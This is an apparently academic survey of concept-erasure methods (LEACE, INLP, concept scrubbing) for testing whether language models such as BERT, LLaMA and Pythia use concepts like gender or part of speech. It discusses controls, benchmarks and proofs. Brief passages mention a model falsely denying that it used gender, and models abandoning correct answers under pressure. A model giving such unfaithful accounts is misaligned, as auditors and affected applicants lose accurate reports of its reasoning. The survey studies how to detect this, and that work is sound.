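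A second result replaces loss with accuracy and avoids the problem. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, and no linear rule identifies gender with accuracy above ½ + ε. Let $p_w$ and $p_m$ be the shares of women and men who get an interview. Guessing "woman" for every interview and "man" for every rejection has accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p_w + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p_m) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_w - p_m)$$

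This guess is a linear rule, so $p_w - p_m$ can be at most 2ε. If the best linear rule is right 52% of the time, the interview rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. The bound holds even if most nurses are women and most engineers are men, provided the whole sample is balanced. To use the bound, a tester must search for the most accurate cut-off rule, because a probe trained with cross-entropy can miss that rule.

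### A linear layer with more outputs

The protection disappears when the last layer chooses among more than two options, because picking the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear operation. Such a layer usually computes one linear score per option and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

Suppose the hospital's model uses the erased representation from the earlier example to assign each applicant to one of four departments. The scores are h₂ + h₃ for the ward, −h₂ − h₃ for the clinic, h₂ − h₃ for the laboratory and h₃ − h₂ for the office.

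| Applicant | (h₂, h₃) | Ward | Clinic | Laboratory | Office | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, a = 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | Ward |
| Woman, a = −2 | (−2, −2) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Clinic |
| Man, a = 2 | (2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 | Laboratory |
| Man, a = −2 | (−2, 2) | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 | Office |

Each score averages zero among women and among men, as linear guardedness requires. Yet the model assigns every woman to the ward or the clinic and every man to the laboratory or the office, with 96% probability in each case. Changing only an applicant's gender changes the department.

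Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. If flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain people of only one gender, then some softmax classifier gives labels that reveal gender almost perfectly. BERT's word-prediction layer chooses among thousands of words, so it may be able to recover an erased property even though it is linear. The developers of amnesic probing had assumed that the layer's linearity ruled this out.

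A tester can sometimes return to the protected case by looking only at whether the model gives "interview" a higher probability than "reject". The logarithm of the ratio between the two softmax probabilities is a difference of two linear scores, so it is linear too, and the two-output bound applies. This works only if no normalisation or other nonlinear step comes between the erasure and the scores.

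The theorem shows that a leaking classifier exists, but not that training would produce one. Ravfogel and colleagues compared classifiers trained to predict professions with classifiers trained to leak gender, using BERT's representations of short biographies after RLACE had removed gender. For 15 pairs of professions, the two-way profession classifiers leaked much less about gender than the two-way classifiers trained to leak it. With 4 to 8 labels, which had nothing to do with professions, classifiers trained to leak gender revealed almost all of it. Each of these larger classifiers formed a small nonlinear network together with the second classifier that reads its labels, so its success adds little to what MLP probes had already shown.

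*LEACE* offers better evidence about ordinary classifiers. For each profession, it measures how often a classifier correctly identifies the women and the men who work in it, then takes the root mean square of the gaps between the two rates. Erasing gender reduced this figure from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the erased representations raised it to 0.158, while accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 78.1%. Much of the remaining gap thus appeared only after refitting, as Canby and colleagues would predict. The gap may also reflect features correlated with gender rather than traces of gender itself.

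### Linear heads and nonlinear blocks

A last layer that outputs a single number, called a linear head, gains nothing from a trace that is uncorrelated with the concept. Suppose the correct output includes a contribution βC from the concept, the erasure removes it, and the head predicts everything else exactly. The remaining error is βC. Now let the head add some multiple s of a trace t that has zero mean and zero covariance with C. The expected squared error becomes

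$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\beta C - s t)^2\big] = \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[C^2] + s^2\,\mathbb{E}[t^2]$$

The cross term is zero, so any use of the trace increases the error. Fel and colleagues prove this as a lemma that, just after the erasure, gradients do not push the model to put weight on the trace.

Under the lemma, a linear head's output can still depend on gender. Suppose a finished screener scores applicants by h₂ + h₃ and interviews those who score above 1. An experienced woman scores 4 and gets an interview, while a man with the same experience scores 0 and does not. The average score is zero for both groups, so the trace does not help the head predict gender's average contribution, but it still changes decisions about individuals.

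A nonlinear block can do more, because it can turn the trace back into a linear signal. Fel and colleagues compared a nonlinear block with a linear head in the small network with seven inputs, refitting the linear eraser during training. With a block of ReLU units above the eraser and refits at least every 10 steps, the network reached 80% accuracy just after a new erasure. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the concept and 65.2% without it, so the network was still using the concept. With only a linear head above the eraser and refits every 10 steps, accuracy fell to 50%, although an MLP probe could still explain 93% of the concept's variance.

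The fall to 50% overstates the effect of losing the concept, because a network without it could have reached 65.2% and the repeated erasures also removed other features that the linear head needed. Still, an MLP could recover the concept from both networks even though only one of them could use it, so recovery by an MLP doesn't show whether the model uses a trace.

The same experiment gives some support to Canby and colleagues. The trace was present as soon as the first eraser was inserted, but the upper block had to learn to read it. Fel and colleagues describe this as a slow process, because strengthening the trace and learning to read it each bring little benefit without the other. During training with refits, the trace grew from 8–9% of the representation's typical size to 27–29%. A frozen model gets no such training, and if it has always had a linear copy of gender, its earlier training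 did little to favor a way of reading a faint nonlinear one.

That argument gives reason to think the model is less likely to use the trace, but does not rule it out. A layer may have learned to multiply or compare activations for some other purpose and happen to decode the trace as well. The argument also does not cover concepts that the original model already stores and uses in nonlinear form.

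### Routes around the erased site

A model can also obtain the concept from somewhere the tester did not edit. Most language models are Transformers, which use attention to copy information between token positions. Canby and colleagues studied how BERT fills the gap in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". They edited only the representation at the gap. This is enough in the last layer, because the prediction depends only on that position. After an edit in an earlier layer, attention could copy the singular number from "boy" to the gap again. Their measurement of behaviour at the last layer is therefore easier to interpret than the same measurement at an earlier layer would be.

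Transformers also pass information from layer to layer through a running sum, known as the residual stream. Each layer l adds its output f to the sum it receives:

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + f_l(r_{l-1})$$

If the tester erases gender only from the layer's output, $f_l$, any gender information already in $r_{l-1}$ passes to later layers unchanged. Erasing gender from the whole sum, $r_{l-1} + f_l$, at every position prevents this, because all later computation then depends on the edited vectors. But later layers can still recover gender from whatever information the eraser left, such as the identity of a first name.

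This makes it harder to tell where a model uses a concept. *LEACE* reports that erasing part of speech from a single layer of BERT changes word prediction only mildly until layer 8, and concludes that the effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. But BERT can rebuild part of speech after an early erasure, while an erasure at layer 11 leaves few later layers in which to rebuild it. Early layers may therefore matter more than a one-layer test suggests.

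### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing, which *LEACE* introduces, tries to close these routes by applying LEACE throughout the network. The tester proceeds from the bottom up:

1. Fit LEACE to the activations at the first layer.
2. Apply it to those activations.
3. Run the edited activations through the next layer.
4. Fit a new LEACE eraser to the result, and repeat until the last layer.

The fitting order matters because each edit changes the activations in later layers. Erasers fitted separately to the unedited model and then applied together could miss the concept if earlier edits have moved it. INLP is unsuitable here because it removes so many dimensions per layer that the model's output would become gibberish.

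The experiment tested how far seven language models from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families rely on part of speech. It used about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to test them, with part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger. Two other interventions served as comparisons. One removed a random subspace of the same size at every layer, choosing a new subspace for each batch of text. The other was SAL, an older eraser that also achieves linear guardedness but does not adjust for correlations between activations. The results are in bits per byte of text, where lower values mean better predictions:

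| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
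| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech with LEACE at least doubled the loss in every model, while random erasure barely changed it. The models were frozen, and whatever nonlinear traces remained did not let them compensate for the erasure. This is the strongest evidence here for Canby and colleagues' objection.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than this after LEACE. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still predict from token frequencies, so scrubbing must also have disrupted other computations. SAL did even more damage, and *LEACE* acknowledges that a tester using SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. A tester using LEACE may also overestimate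 it, though to a lesser degree.

Scrubbing also leaves some routes open. Within a single layer, a nonlinear block can decode a trace and use the result before the next eraser acts. The experiment edited the input to each block just after normalisation. In LLaMA and Pythia, the running sum bypasses that step, so information can travel along it to the final prediction layer unless the tester also edits that layer's input. These gaps do not weaken the evidence from a large drop in performance, but they would matter if scrubbing had produced no change.

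### Evidence that the information used is mostly linear

Kumon and Yanaka (2025) use concept scrubbing to argue that nonlinear traces hardly matter, at least for syntax. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, they trained small Transformers from scratch to translate English into Japanese or convert it into logical formulas. In the training sentences, prepositional phrases modified only direct objects, as in "broke a cup on the table". The models then had to handle phrases that modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat", or subjects.

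On indirect objects, the full models gave exactly the right output for 47% of translations and 55% of formulas. Kumon and Yanaka searched each model for a subnetwork, a subset of its weights, that did better, and found ones that scored 91% on both tasks. They then scrubbed two kinds of syntactic information: where phrases begin and end, and the grammatical relations between words. Fully removing either kind reduced the subnetworks' accuracy almost to zero, except for grammatical relations in translation. They infer that most of the syntactic information the models used was linear, since the models could not work without it.

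This is a reasonable inference for the cases where accuracy collapsed. A control experiment suggests that the erasure did not simply destroy the representation. After erasure, a linear classifier still translated all the individual content words correctly in 81% to 90% of sentences, compared with 88% to 90% before. But the main tasks counted an output as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly, so slight damage to other information could also have caused many failures.

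As a second check, Kumon and Yanaka trained linear probes on the last encoder layer after scrubbing and measured the share of sentences in which a probe labelled every word correctly. The share was 0% in almost every case, with maximum values of 9.7% and 1.3% in the exceptions. They conclude that the influence of nonlinear features "should be negligible".

The probe check cannot support that conclusion, because a linear probe cannot detect nonlinear information. Even for linear information, the measure is weak. If its errors were independent, a probe that labelled half the words correctly would get every word right in only about one in a thousand ten-word sentences. The probe could therefore score 0% and still recover many of the labels. The 9.7% occurred after all grammatical relations were removed, which was also the kind of erasure that left some translation accuracy intact.

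Incomplete erasure matters most where performance survived. Removing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects reduced the subnetworks' accuracy by much less than removing all phrase boundaries. Kumon and Yanaka conclude from this smaller drop that the subnetworks partly solved the task without using syntactic structure. But a subnetwork that read the same structure from a nonlinear trace left after erasure would have shown the same small drop. The collapse in accuracy after broader erasures makes this explanation less likely, but does not test it.

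### Measuring use in a frozen model

A tester can find out whether a frozen model uses what an eraser leaves by keeping the eraser in place and varying the concept in the input. For the résumé screener, the tester runs pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and pronouns through the erased model. This doesn't require a probe. If the interview probabilities differ more within these pairs than when the tester swaps one woman's name for another's, information about gender is getting through or around the eraser, and the later layers are using it.

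The tester should average the absolute differences, because signed differences can cancel. With the linear score h₂ + h₃, changing a man to a woman raises the score by 4 for an experienced applicant and lowers it by 4 for an inexperienced one. These changes average to zero, but their absolute values average 4.

Measures that test only the erased direction can miss this use completely. Fel and colleagues describe several ways to measure a model's reliance on a concept, such as deleting the activation's component along the concept's direction, replacing that component with another applicant's, or computing how sensitive the output is to it. For a linear output, each measure is zero exactly when that direction has no weight in the output. In the example with three activations, all of these measures are zero for the gender direction, although the screener's decisions depend entirely on gender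 through the other two activations.

Linear probes on the layers above the eraser can help locate where a trace becomes usable. If a probe is at chance just after the erasure but succeeds two layers later, with all the model's weights frozen, the model's own computation has made the concept readable again. To test whether the concept came through the erasure site or around it, the tester can insert the erased activations from the woman's résumé at the same site while the model processes the man's. If the output changes, the information passed through the site. If the output stays the same after this swap but differs between the two full résumés, the information took another route. Neither step shows whether the concept affects the final decision unless the tester also measures the output.

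The erased model can treat paired résumés differently even if the original model did not use gender. In the nursing example, the original screener used only occupation, and LEACE introduced gender into the activation that the screener used. The tester should therefore also run the same pairs through the unedited model. That comparison directly tests whether changing gender changes the decision, while the comparison with the eraser in place tests whether an unchanged decision after erasure is informative.

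## Wrong verdicts from incomplete or damaging erasure

An erasure test yields a single number, the change in the model's behaviour. Let T be the change that would follow if the tester removed the concept completely and removed nothing else. Let R be the part of T that never appears, because usable information survived at the site (a breach of premise 1) or arrived by another route (premise 3). Let D be the change that comes from damage to other features (premise 2). If these contributions simply add up, the tester measures

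$$M = T - R + D$$

Suppose completely removing gender would lower a model's accuracy by 10 points. If a proxy lets the model keep all 10, the tester measures zero and reaches a false null verdict, as would have happened with Jiang's parity models. If the model never used gender but the erasure destroys occupation information, T is zero but D is positive, and the tester reaches a false positive verdict, as with the clean classifiers that Kumar and colleagues damaged. The two errors can also cancel. If the true loss is 10 points and R and D are both 6, the tester measures the correct 10 points by luck.

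### Wrong rankings

Many explanations rank concepts, for example by saying that experience mattered more than education. A ranking can be wrong even when every concept in it passes the test. Suppose that concept A accounts for 40 points of a model's accuracy and concept B for 30. Half of A's contribution comes from information encoded linearly and half from information encoded nonlinearly, while all of B's comes from information encoded linearly. LEACE removes only the linear information, so accuracy falls by 20 points when A is erased and by 30 when B is erased, and B is wrongly ranked above A.

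| Concept | True effect (T) | Kept through the trace (R) | Measured effect (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The tester concludes that B matters more. A new linear probe does not reveal the error, because its accuracy falls to chance for both concepts. The order reverses once the erasure leaves more than a quarter of A's effect of 40 in place, because A's measured effect then falls below B's 30. If the erasure had left half of each effect in place, the tester would have measured 20 for A and 15 for B, and ranked them correctly. A correct ranking therefore depends more on whether the erasures are equally complete than on how complete they are.

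### Redundant routes

Redundancy can reduce a concept's measured effect to zero. Suppose that a concept contributes 40 points to the output through two routes, either of which can carry all of the information. Erasing the concept from either route alone has no effect, because the other still works. The 40-point drop appears only when the concept is erased from both. If each route instead carried half of the information, erasing the concept from either one would cause a 20-point drop.

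The second route may be inactive until the first one fails. Researchers who delete parts of a network, such as attention heads, call this self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes how later parts adjust to a deletion, so that the behaviour partly survives and the tester underestimates how much the deleted part contributed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) discusses what the "true effect" of a part would be if its loss were perfectly repaired, since one could call the part either irrelevant or important but compensated for.

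The second description is usually the right one for an explanation, because a statement like "The decision rests on experience" is about what the model did on this occasion. Erasure tests whether the model could have reached the same decision without that information, and a model with a backup could have done so even if it was using the information.

*Explorations of Self-Repair* also gives a reason to think the method can still be useful. A few parts of a network usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large proportional underestimate may not change which ones look important. But repair is sometimes complete, and sometimes it overshoots, which makes a deletion appear to help. Parts of borderline importance may also be misclassified.

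One remedy is to combine removals. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) starts from a set of parts already removed and looks for others that become important only once those are gone. A tester could do the same with a concept by erasing it at one site and then checking whether a second erasure elsewhere now has an effect. Each added erasure also does more damage, so a drop after several erasures is weaker evidence unless the tester measures that damage separately.

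### Scoring an explanation by its concepts

*NeuroFaith* turns individual verdicts into a score for a whole explanation. A second language model picks out the concepts that an explanation names, choosing from a labelled list. If there are p of them, and I(c) is the measured importance of concept c, the score is

$$F = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\mathbf{1}[I(c_i) > 0]$$

which is the share of named concepts that count as important. In one example, a model explained its classification of a contract clause by naming post-termination obligations, the duration of surviving terms and the survival of payment obligations. Two of the three passed, for a score of 0.67.

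The method measures a concept's importance by subtracting λδ from the activations at the last token of the input, where δ is the difference between the mean activations of texts with and without the concept. It does this in every layer where a linear probe detects the concept well enough, raising the strength λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The importance is the slope of a line fitted to the probability of the original prediction as λ rises, set to zero if a t-test gives a p-value above 0.01. The signs conflict as written, because removing a concept that supports a prediction should give a negative slope, but the score counts positive ones. The intended rule is presumably to count concepts whose removal lowers the probability.

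*NeuroFaith* calls subtracting a concept vector "concept erasure", but it is weaker than LEACE or mean projection. Subtracting the same vector from every text's activations shifts texts with and without the concept equally, so the gap between the two groups stays the same. For a text that contains the concept, the full subtraction does move the activations to where those of an average text without it would lie. But it leaves nonlinear traces, and attention can copy the concept back from earlier tokens between edits.

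The score was highest for Gemma-2 9B on news articles and for Mistral 7B on legal clauses:

| Model | News, correct predictions | News, wrong predictions | Legal clauses, correct | Legal clauses, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

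These figures mix the honesty of the explanations with the accuracy of the test. Let u be the share of named concepts that the model really used, s the chance that the test detects a used concept, and a the chance that it flags an unused one. The expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[F] = u\,s + (1-u)\,a$$

Suppose an explanation names five concepts and the model used four of them. If the test detects only two of the four and flags nothing else, the score is 0.4 instead of 0.8, and a mostly faithful explanation looks mostly unfaithful. But if s and a are both 0.96, every explanation scores about 0.96, whichever concepts it names. The gap between the 9B and 27B Gemma models on news may therefore mean that the larger model's explanations are less faithful, or that the subtraction works less well on that model.

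Some verdicts may be false alarms. The news concepts include "global politics", "foreign affairs", "international relations" and "international events", which all tend to appear in articles of the class "world". The mean difference for any one of them will contain much of what separates world news from sport, so subtracting it could lower the probability of "world" even if the model never used that concept.

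The significance test doesn't help much, because it measures how closely the response follows a straight line and depends little on the size of the response. A steady fall in probability from 90.0% to 89.9% over the eleven steps gives a highly significant slope, so the concept counts as important. But if the probability stays at 90% until the last step and then drops to 10%, the t-statistic is only about −1.7, and the concept counts as unimportant. *NeuroFaith* includes no comparison with random directions, which would have given an estimate of a.

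For questions that need two steps, such as the home country of the director of *Persona*, the method asks the model to put its own early activations into words, rather than intervening, and checks whether the intermediate answer named in the explanation (here Ingmar Bergman) appears. *NeuroFaith* labels between 15% and 20% of correct answers "explainer parrot", meaning that the explanation was right but this check did not find the intermediate answer. The label suggests that the model made up its reasoning afterwards, but the result would be the same if the model's description of its activations left out a name that they encoded.

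### When the model denies using a concept

In these scores, a false null verdict counts against a faithful explanation, but in an audit it supports an unfaithful one. If the résumé screener outputs "Gender played no part" and a test fails to detect its use of gender, the null verdict appears to confirm a false statement. This gives the employer a reason to stop investigating, whereas a low score might prompt someone to check again.

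A pass is stronger evidence when the test detects real use more often. Suppose an auditor checks 100 such denials, 40 of them false, with a test that wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. If the test detects half of the false denials, 77 denials pass and 20 of those are false, so a pass lowers the chance that a denial is false only from 40% to 26%. If it detects 90% of them, 61 pass and 4 of those are false, or about 7%.

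### Testing the estimates against known effects

Detection rates are hard to measure because the true effect of a concept is usually unknown. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built texts for which it is known. They wrote a causal model of each situation, with equations for how a disease, for instance, produces symptoms. They drew a value for each concept and had GPT-4o write a text from those values, an invented persona and a template taken from real writing. To change a concept, they gave it a new value, used the equations to update everything that depends on it, and had GPT-4o write a new text, called a structural counterfactual, with the same persona and template. They used the difference between a model's predictions on the two texts as the reference effect and compared eight explanation methods against it.

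The benchmark has three sets of texts: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Toker and colleagues studied five models: DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 1.5B, each fine-tuned for the task, and Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o without fine-tuning. They tested LEACE only on the symptom descriptions and only on the three fine-tuned models. Erasing "headache" has a clear meaning because a patient can lack a headache. The researchers considered erasure ill-defined for gender, because the alternative to one value is another value rather than a natural state of absence.

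LEACE's estimate of a symptom's effect was the change in prediction after erasure. The error score is the average of three measures of distance between the estimated and reference effects, and a perfect score is 0. The ranking score is the share of comparisons in which the estimates order two changes correctly, and guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method (error / ranking score) | DeBERTa-v3 | T5 | Qwen-2.5 |
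|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.62 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.41 |
| Rewriting the text with a language model | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.46 |
| Matching to texts with similar general meaning | 0.43 / 0.72 | 0.41 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.68 |
| Matching with a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.73 |

LEACE ranked the effects on individual texts no better than guessing. The matching methods, which find similar existing texts with the desired value of the concept and compare predictions, did much better. The fine-tuned matching method has an unfair advantage on DeBERTa-v3, because it measures similarity with a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, but it also led on the other two models. LEACE did somewhat better when effects were averaged over all texts. It put 12 to 14 of the 21 possible pairs of the seven symptoms in the right order, compared with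 17 to 19 for the fine-tuned matching method.

Surviving traces don't explain all of these errors, because even a perfect LEACE erasure estimates something other than the effect of removing a symptom. It moves texts with and without the symptom to the overall mean. If a share p of texts mention the symptom, those texts move on average only 1 − p of the distance to the "absent" group. That is a fifth of the way for a symptom in 80% of texts and four fifths for one in 20%. If these two symptoms had equal effects, their estimates would differ by a factor of four.

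The data cause two further problems. Dizziness and sensitivity to light both point to migraine, so erasing one also removes some of the evidence carried by the other, which violates premise 2. The benchmark also gives explanation methods only 500 texts to learn from, fewer than the number of activations in any of the three models. Linear guardedness on such a small sample is weak evidence of guardedness on new texts. The results show that LEACE-based estimates were unreliable in this setting, but they don't show how much each problem contributed.

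The benchmark also indicates how small an effect an audit may need to detect. When Toker and colleagues changed an applicant's gender, the absolute changes in GPT-4o's probabilities for the three ratings added up to 0.208 on average, so about 10 percentage points of probability moved between ratings. This was GPT-4o's weakest response to any of the eight concepts, and it does not prove that gender itself mattered. Education and work experience could also have changed, because gender affects both in the causal model, and some of the shift may come from GPT-4o's rewording of the statement. Still, an erasure test that would miss a 10-point shift could not support a denial that a concept affected the ratings.

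### Amnesic probing with better erasers

For the part-of-speech and dependency experiments on BERT, no true effects are available, so the evidence has to come from controls. The 2025 re-run by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used two, with three erasers. These are the results when BERT could see the word it had to predict, where its accuracy was 94.1% before any erasure:

| Property | Eraser | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions | After restoring the true labels |
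|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
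| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The choice of eraser changed the ranking. With INLP, dependency appears to matter most, since erasing it lowers accuracy by 85 points, compared with 80 for fine part of speech. With LEACE, erasing dependency lowers accuracy by 7 points, and erasing fine part of speech lowers it by 23. The LEACE ranking is more credible because LEACE does far less damage. The experiment covers one small model, and the published figures come from a single run.

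Removing an equal number of random directions is a control against false positives from general damage, and INLP failed it for dependency and fine part of speech. The comparison was harsher on INLP than it looks, because the random directions removed more of the representation. BERT's representation has 768 dimensions, so 779 random directions span all of it, and removing them leaves nothing. INLP's own 779 directions overlapped, so removing them lowered the rank of the data (the number of independent dimensions it occupies) by 629, from 739 to about 110.

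With the better erasers, the comparison with random removal is too lenient instead. Removing 41 random directions takes away about 5% of a representation's squared length, while mean projection took away about 31% when it removed dependency, judging by the similarity between representations before and after. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own control. Its random subspace matches the targeted one in size and location, but not in how much of the model's activity passes through it. A larger drop after targeted removal could therefore mean only that the model uses those directions heavily for something.

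The second control restores the true labels to check whether losing the property is enough to explain the drop. Performance recovered almost completely after mean projection and LEACE but less after INLP, which fits the view that INLP destroys more.

But this control is easy to pass. Accuracy was above the original 94.1% in seven of the nine cases. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, accuracy was between 62% and 67%, up from 57% originally, because the true part of speech or dependency is a clue to the missing word. INLP passed this version of the control for dependency, even though random removal had done more harm. A fairer comparison would add the same labels to unaltered representations and retrain in the same way, to show how much of the recovery comes from the labels alone.

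### Closer controls

Some recent work on steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, uses stricter comparisons that would also suit erasure. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a direction with three kinds of random ones. The first matches only its length. The second is a random combination of the eight directions along which the activations vary most, which addresses the problem of unequal activity. For the third, the tester refits the direction on the same pairs of examples but randomly swaps which member of each pair is labelled as having the concept. If this scrambled direction works as well as the real one, the effect came from the data and the fitting procedure rather than from the concept.

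Scrambling leaves some of the original direction behind through chance imbalances, which makes the control somewhat too strict. With n pairs, the remainder is typically 1/√n of the original size, or a fifth with 25 pairs. Eftekharizadeh's scrambled directions reproduced most of the real effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), however, the real directions shifted behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the scrambled directions and other controls had effects near zero. One of those controls was matched on how much it disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts, which comes closest of all the controls to measuring D directly.

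Another way to check for general damage is to remove a direction that failed an earlier quality check. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that separates cases where a model drops a correct answer under pressure from cases where it holds firm. They required an AUROC of at least 0.70 on held-out questions. The direction in Qwen2.5-7B passed with 0.778, and removing it cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 17.8% to 13.0%, a fall of 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). The direction in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with 0.632, and removing it changed the rate by −2.1 points (interval −5.9 to +2.1).

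The control is too imprecise to support Aamir and Bin Adil's conclusion that the intervention does not simply disturb the model, since the control's interval includes a fall of 4.8 points. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with an interval from roughly 8 points in favour of the real direction to 3 points against it. The control also came from a different model, which may react differently to the same kind of edit. A rejected direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have been more informative.

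**Refitted probes.** The controls so far protect against false positives, but none would reveal a proxy that kept the behaviour unchanged. To detect one, the tester needs to train new linear and nonlinear probes on the altered representations. These probes check only premise 1, not premise 3.

One nonlinear probe may not be enough to check erasure. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses a five-layer neural network as its main check, then tries three other kinds of probe on the same erased representations. In one test, the paper erased dialect from representations of tweets labelled by whether they mention another user. Always guessing the more common dialect was right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer network reached 52.9%, and a support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between groups, reached 56.0%. The simplest method, a nearest-neighbour probe that only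 looks up the most similar examples, reached 57.3%. A tester using only the four-layer network would have measured less than half of the nearest-neighbour probe's advantage over guessing.

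## The guarantees a verdict needs and the methods that offer them

Even if every probe a tester trains on an altered representation fails to recover the concept, another kind of probe might succeed. A null verdict would be safer with a proof that no later layer could recover the concept. Let r be the eraser, and let F be everything the model computes from the erased site onwards. Assume that the output depends on the input only through that site, as premise 3 requires.

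Suppose that r(h) is statistically independent of C, so the altered activations have the same distribution for women and men. Then F(r(h)) is also independent of C, because no computation can create a dependence that its input lacks. If F(r(h)) equals F(h) for every résumé, the original output must be independent of C as well:

$$r(h) \perp C \ \text{ and } \ F(r(h)) = F(h) \;\Rightarrow\; F(h) \perp C$$

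This argument covers linear copies, nonlinear traces and correlated features alike, and the tester does not need to know how F works.

However, the conclusion is only about statistical independence. In the layer with activations (C, a, aC), a is experience relative to the average. If the screener offers an interview whenever aC is positive, it interviews women with above-average experience and men with below-average experience. An eraser that outputs (0, 0, aC) changes no decision, and its output is fully independent of gender because aC has the same distribution for both genders. The tester correctly concludes that the decisions are statistically unrelated to gender, even though changing any applicant's gender would reverse the decision.

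The tester could have learned the same thing by comparing the interview rates of women and men, without erasing anything. Erasure has an advantage when the output is a long text, because checking that two texts match is easier than measuring how thousands of texts depend on gender.

### Changes that correlation alone forces

The same argument limits positive verdicts. If the output correlates with C for any reason, an eraser that achieves independence from C must change the output. The nursing screener uses only occupation, but it interviews 90% of women and 10% of men. After a complete erasure, the two rates must be equal, so at least one must change.

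Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a general bound for classifiers that predict a true label. A tester can apply it by using the model's original decision as the label. Let $p_w$ and $p_m$ be the original interview rates for women and men, and let $\eta_w$ and $\eta_m$ be the shares of each group whose decision changes. Then complete erasure requires

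$$\eta_w + \eta_m \ \ge\ |p_w - p_m|$$

For the nursing screener, the right-hand side is 0.8. With equal numbers of women and men, complete erasure must change at least 40% of all decisions, even though gender affected none of them. A control that deletes random directions would not reveal the problem, because random deletion does not have to equalise the rates.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, describe a hypothetical language model with two activations, one for whether a verb is singular or plural and one for which verb it is. In the model's text, 70% of the verbs are "go", always singular, and 30% are "walk", always plural. Deleting the first activation removes grammatical number itself, but the choice of verb still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. A linear projection can remove all of that information only by deleting both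 activations. Guerner and colleagues therefore break the correlation by pairing the number component of one text with the other component of another, and measure the information that remains. By that measure, deleting the first activation erases number completely.

The correlation between occupation and gender is enough to explain a change of about 40%. A larger change does not prove that the model uses gender either, since most erasers do more damage than erasure requires.

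### Independence among similar applicants

A tester can narrow the requirement by choosing a variable W, such as occupation, and requiring independence only among inputs with the same value of W. If this holds and the output does not change, the same reasoning gives

$$r(h) \perp C \mid W \ \text{ and } \ F(r(h)) = F(h) \;\Rightarrow\; F(h) \perp C \mid W$$

In the nursing example, an eraser that keeps only occupation meets this condition and leaves every decision unchanged. The tester can conclude that women and men with the same occupation have the same chance of an interview. Erasure no longer changes the output by removing occupation, so a positive verdict is less likely to be a false alarm. TC-LEACE is designed for the linear version of this goal.

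Conditioning also detects the screener that uses aC. Among applicants with the same experience, aC determines gender exactly, so the eraser that outputs (0, 0, aC) fails the condition. Any eraser that meets the condition must change at least half of the decisions, because at each level of experience the screener interviews everyone of one gender and nobody of the other.

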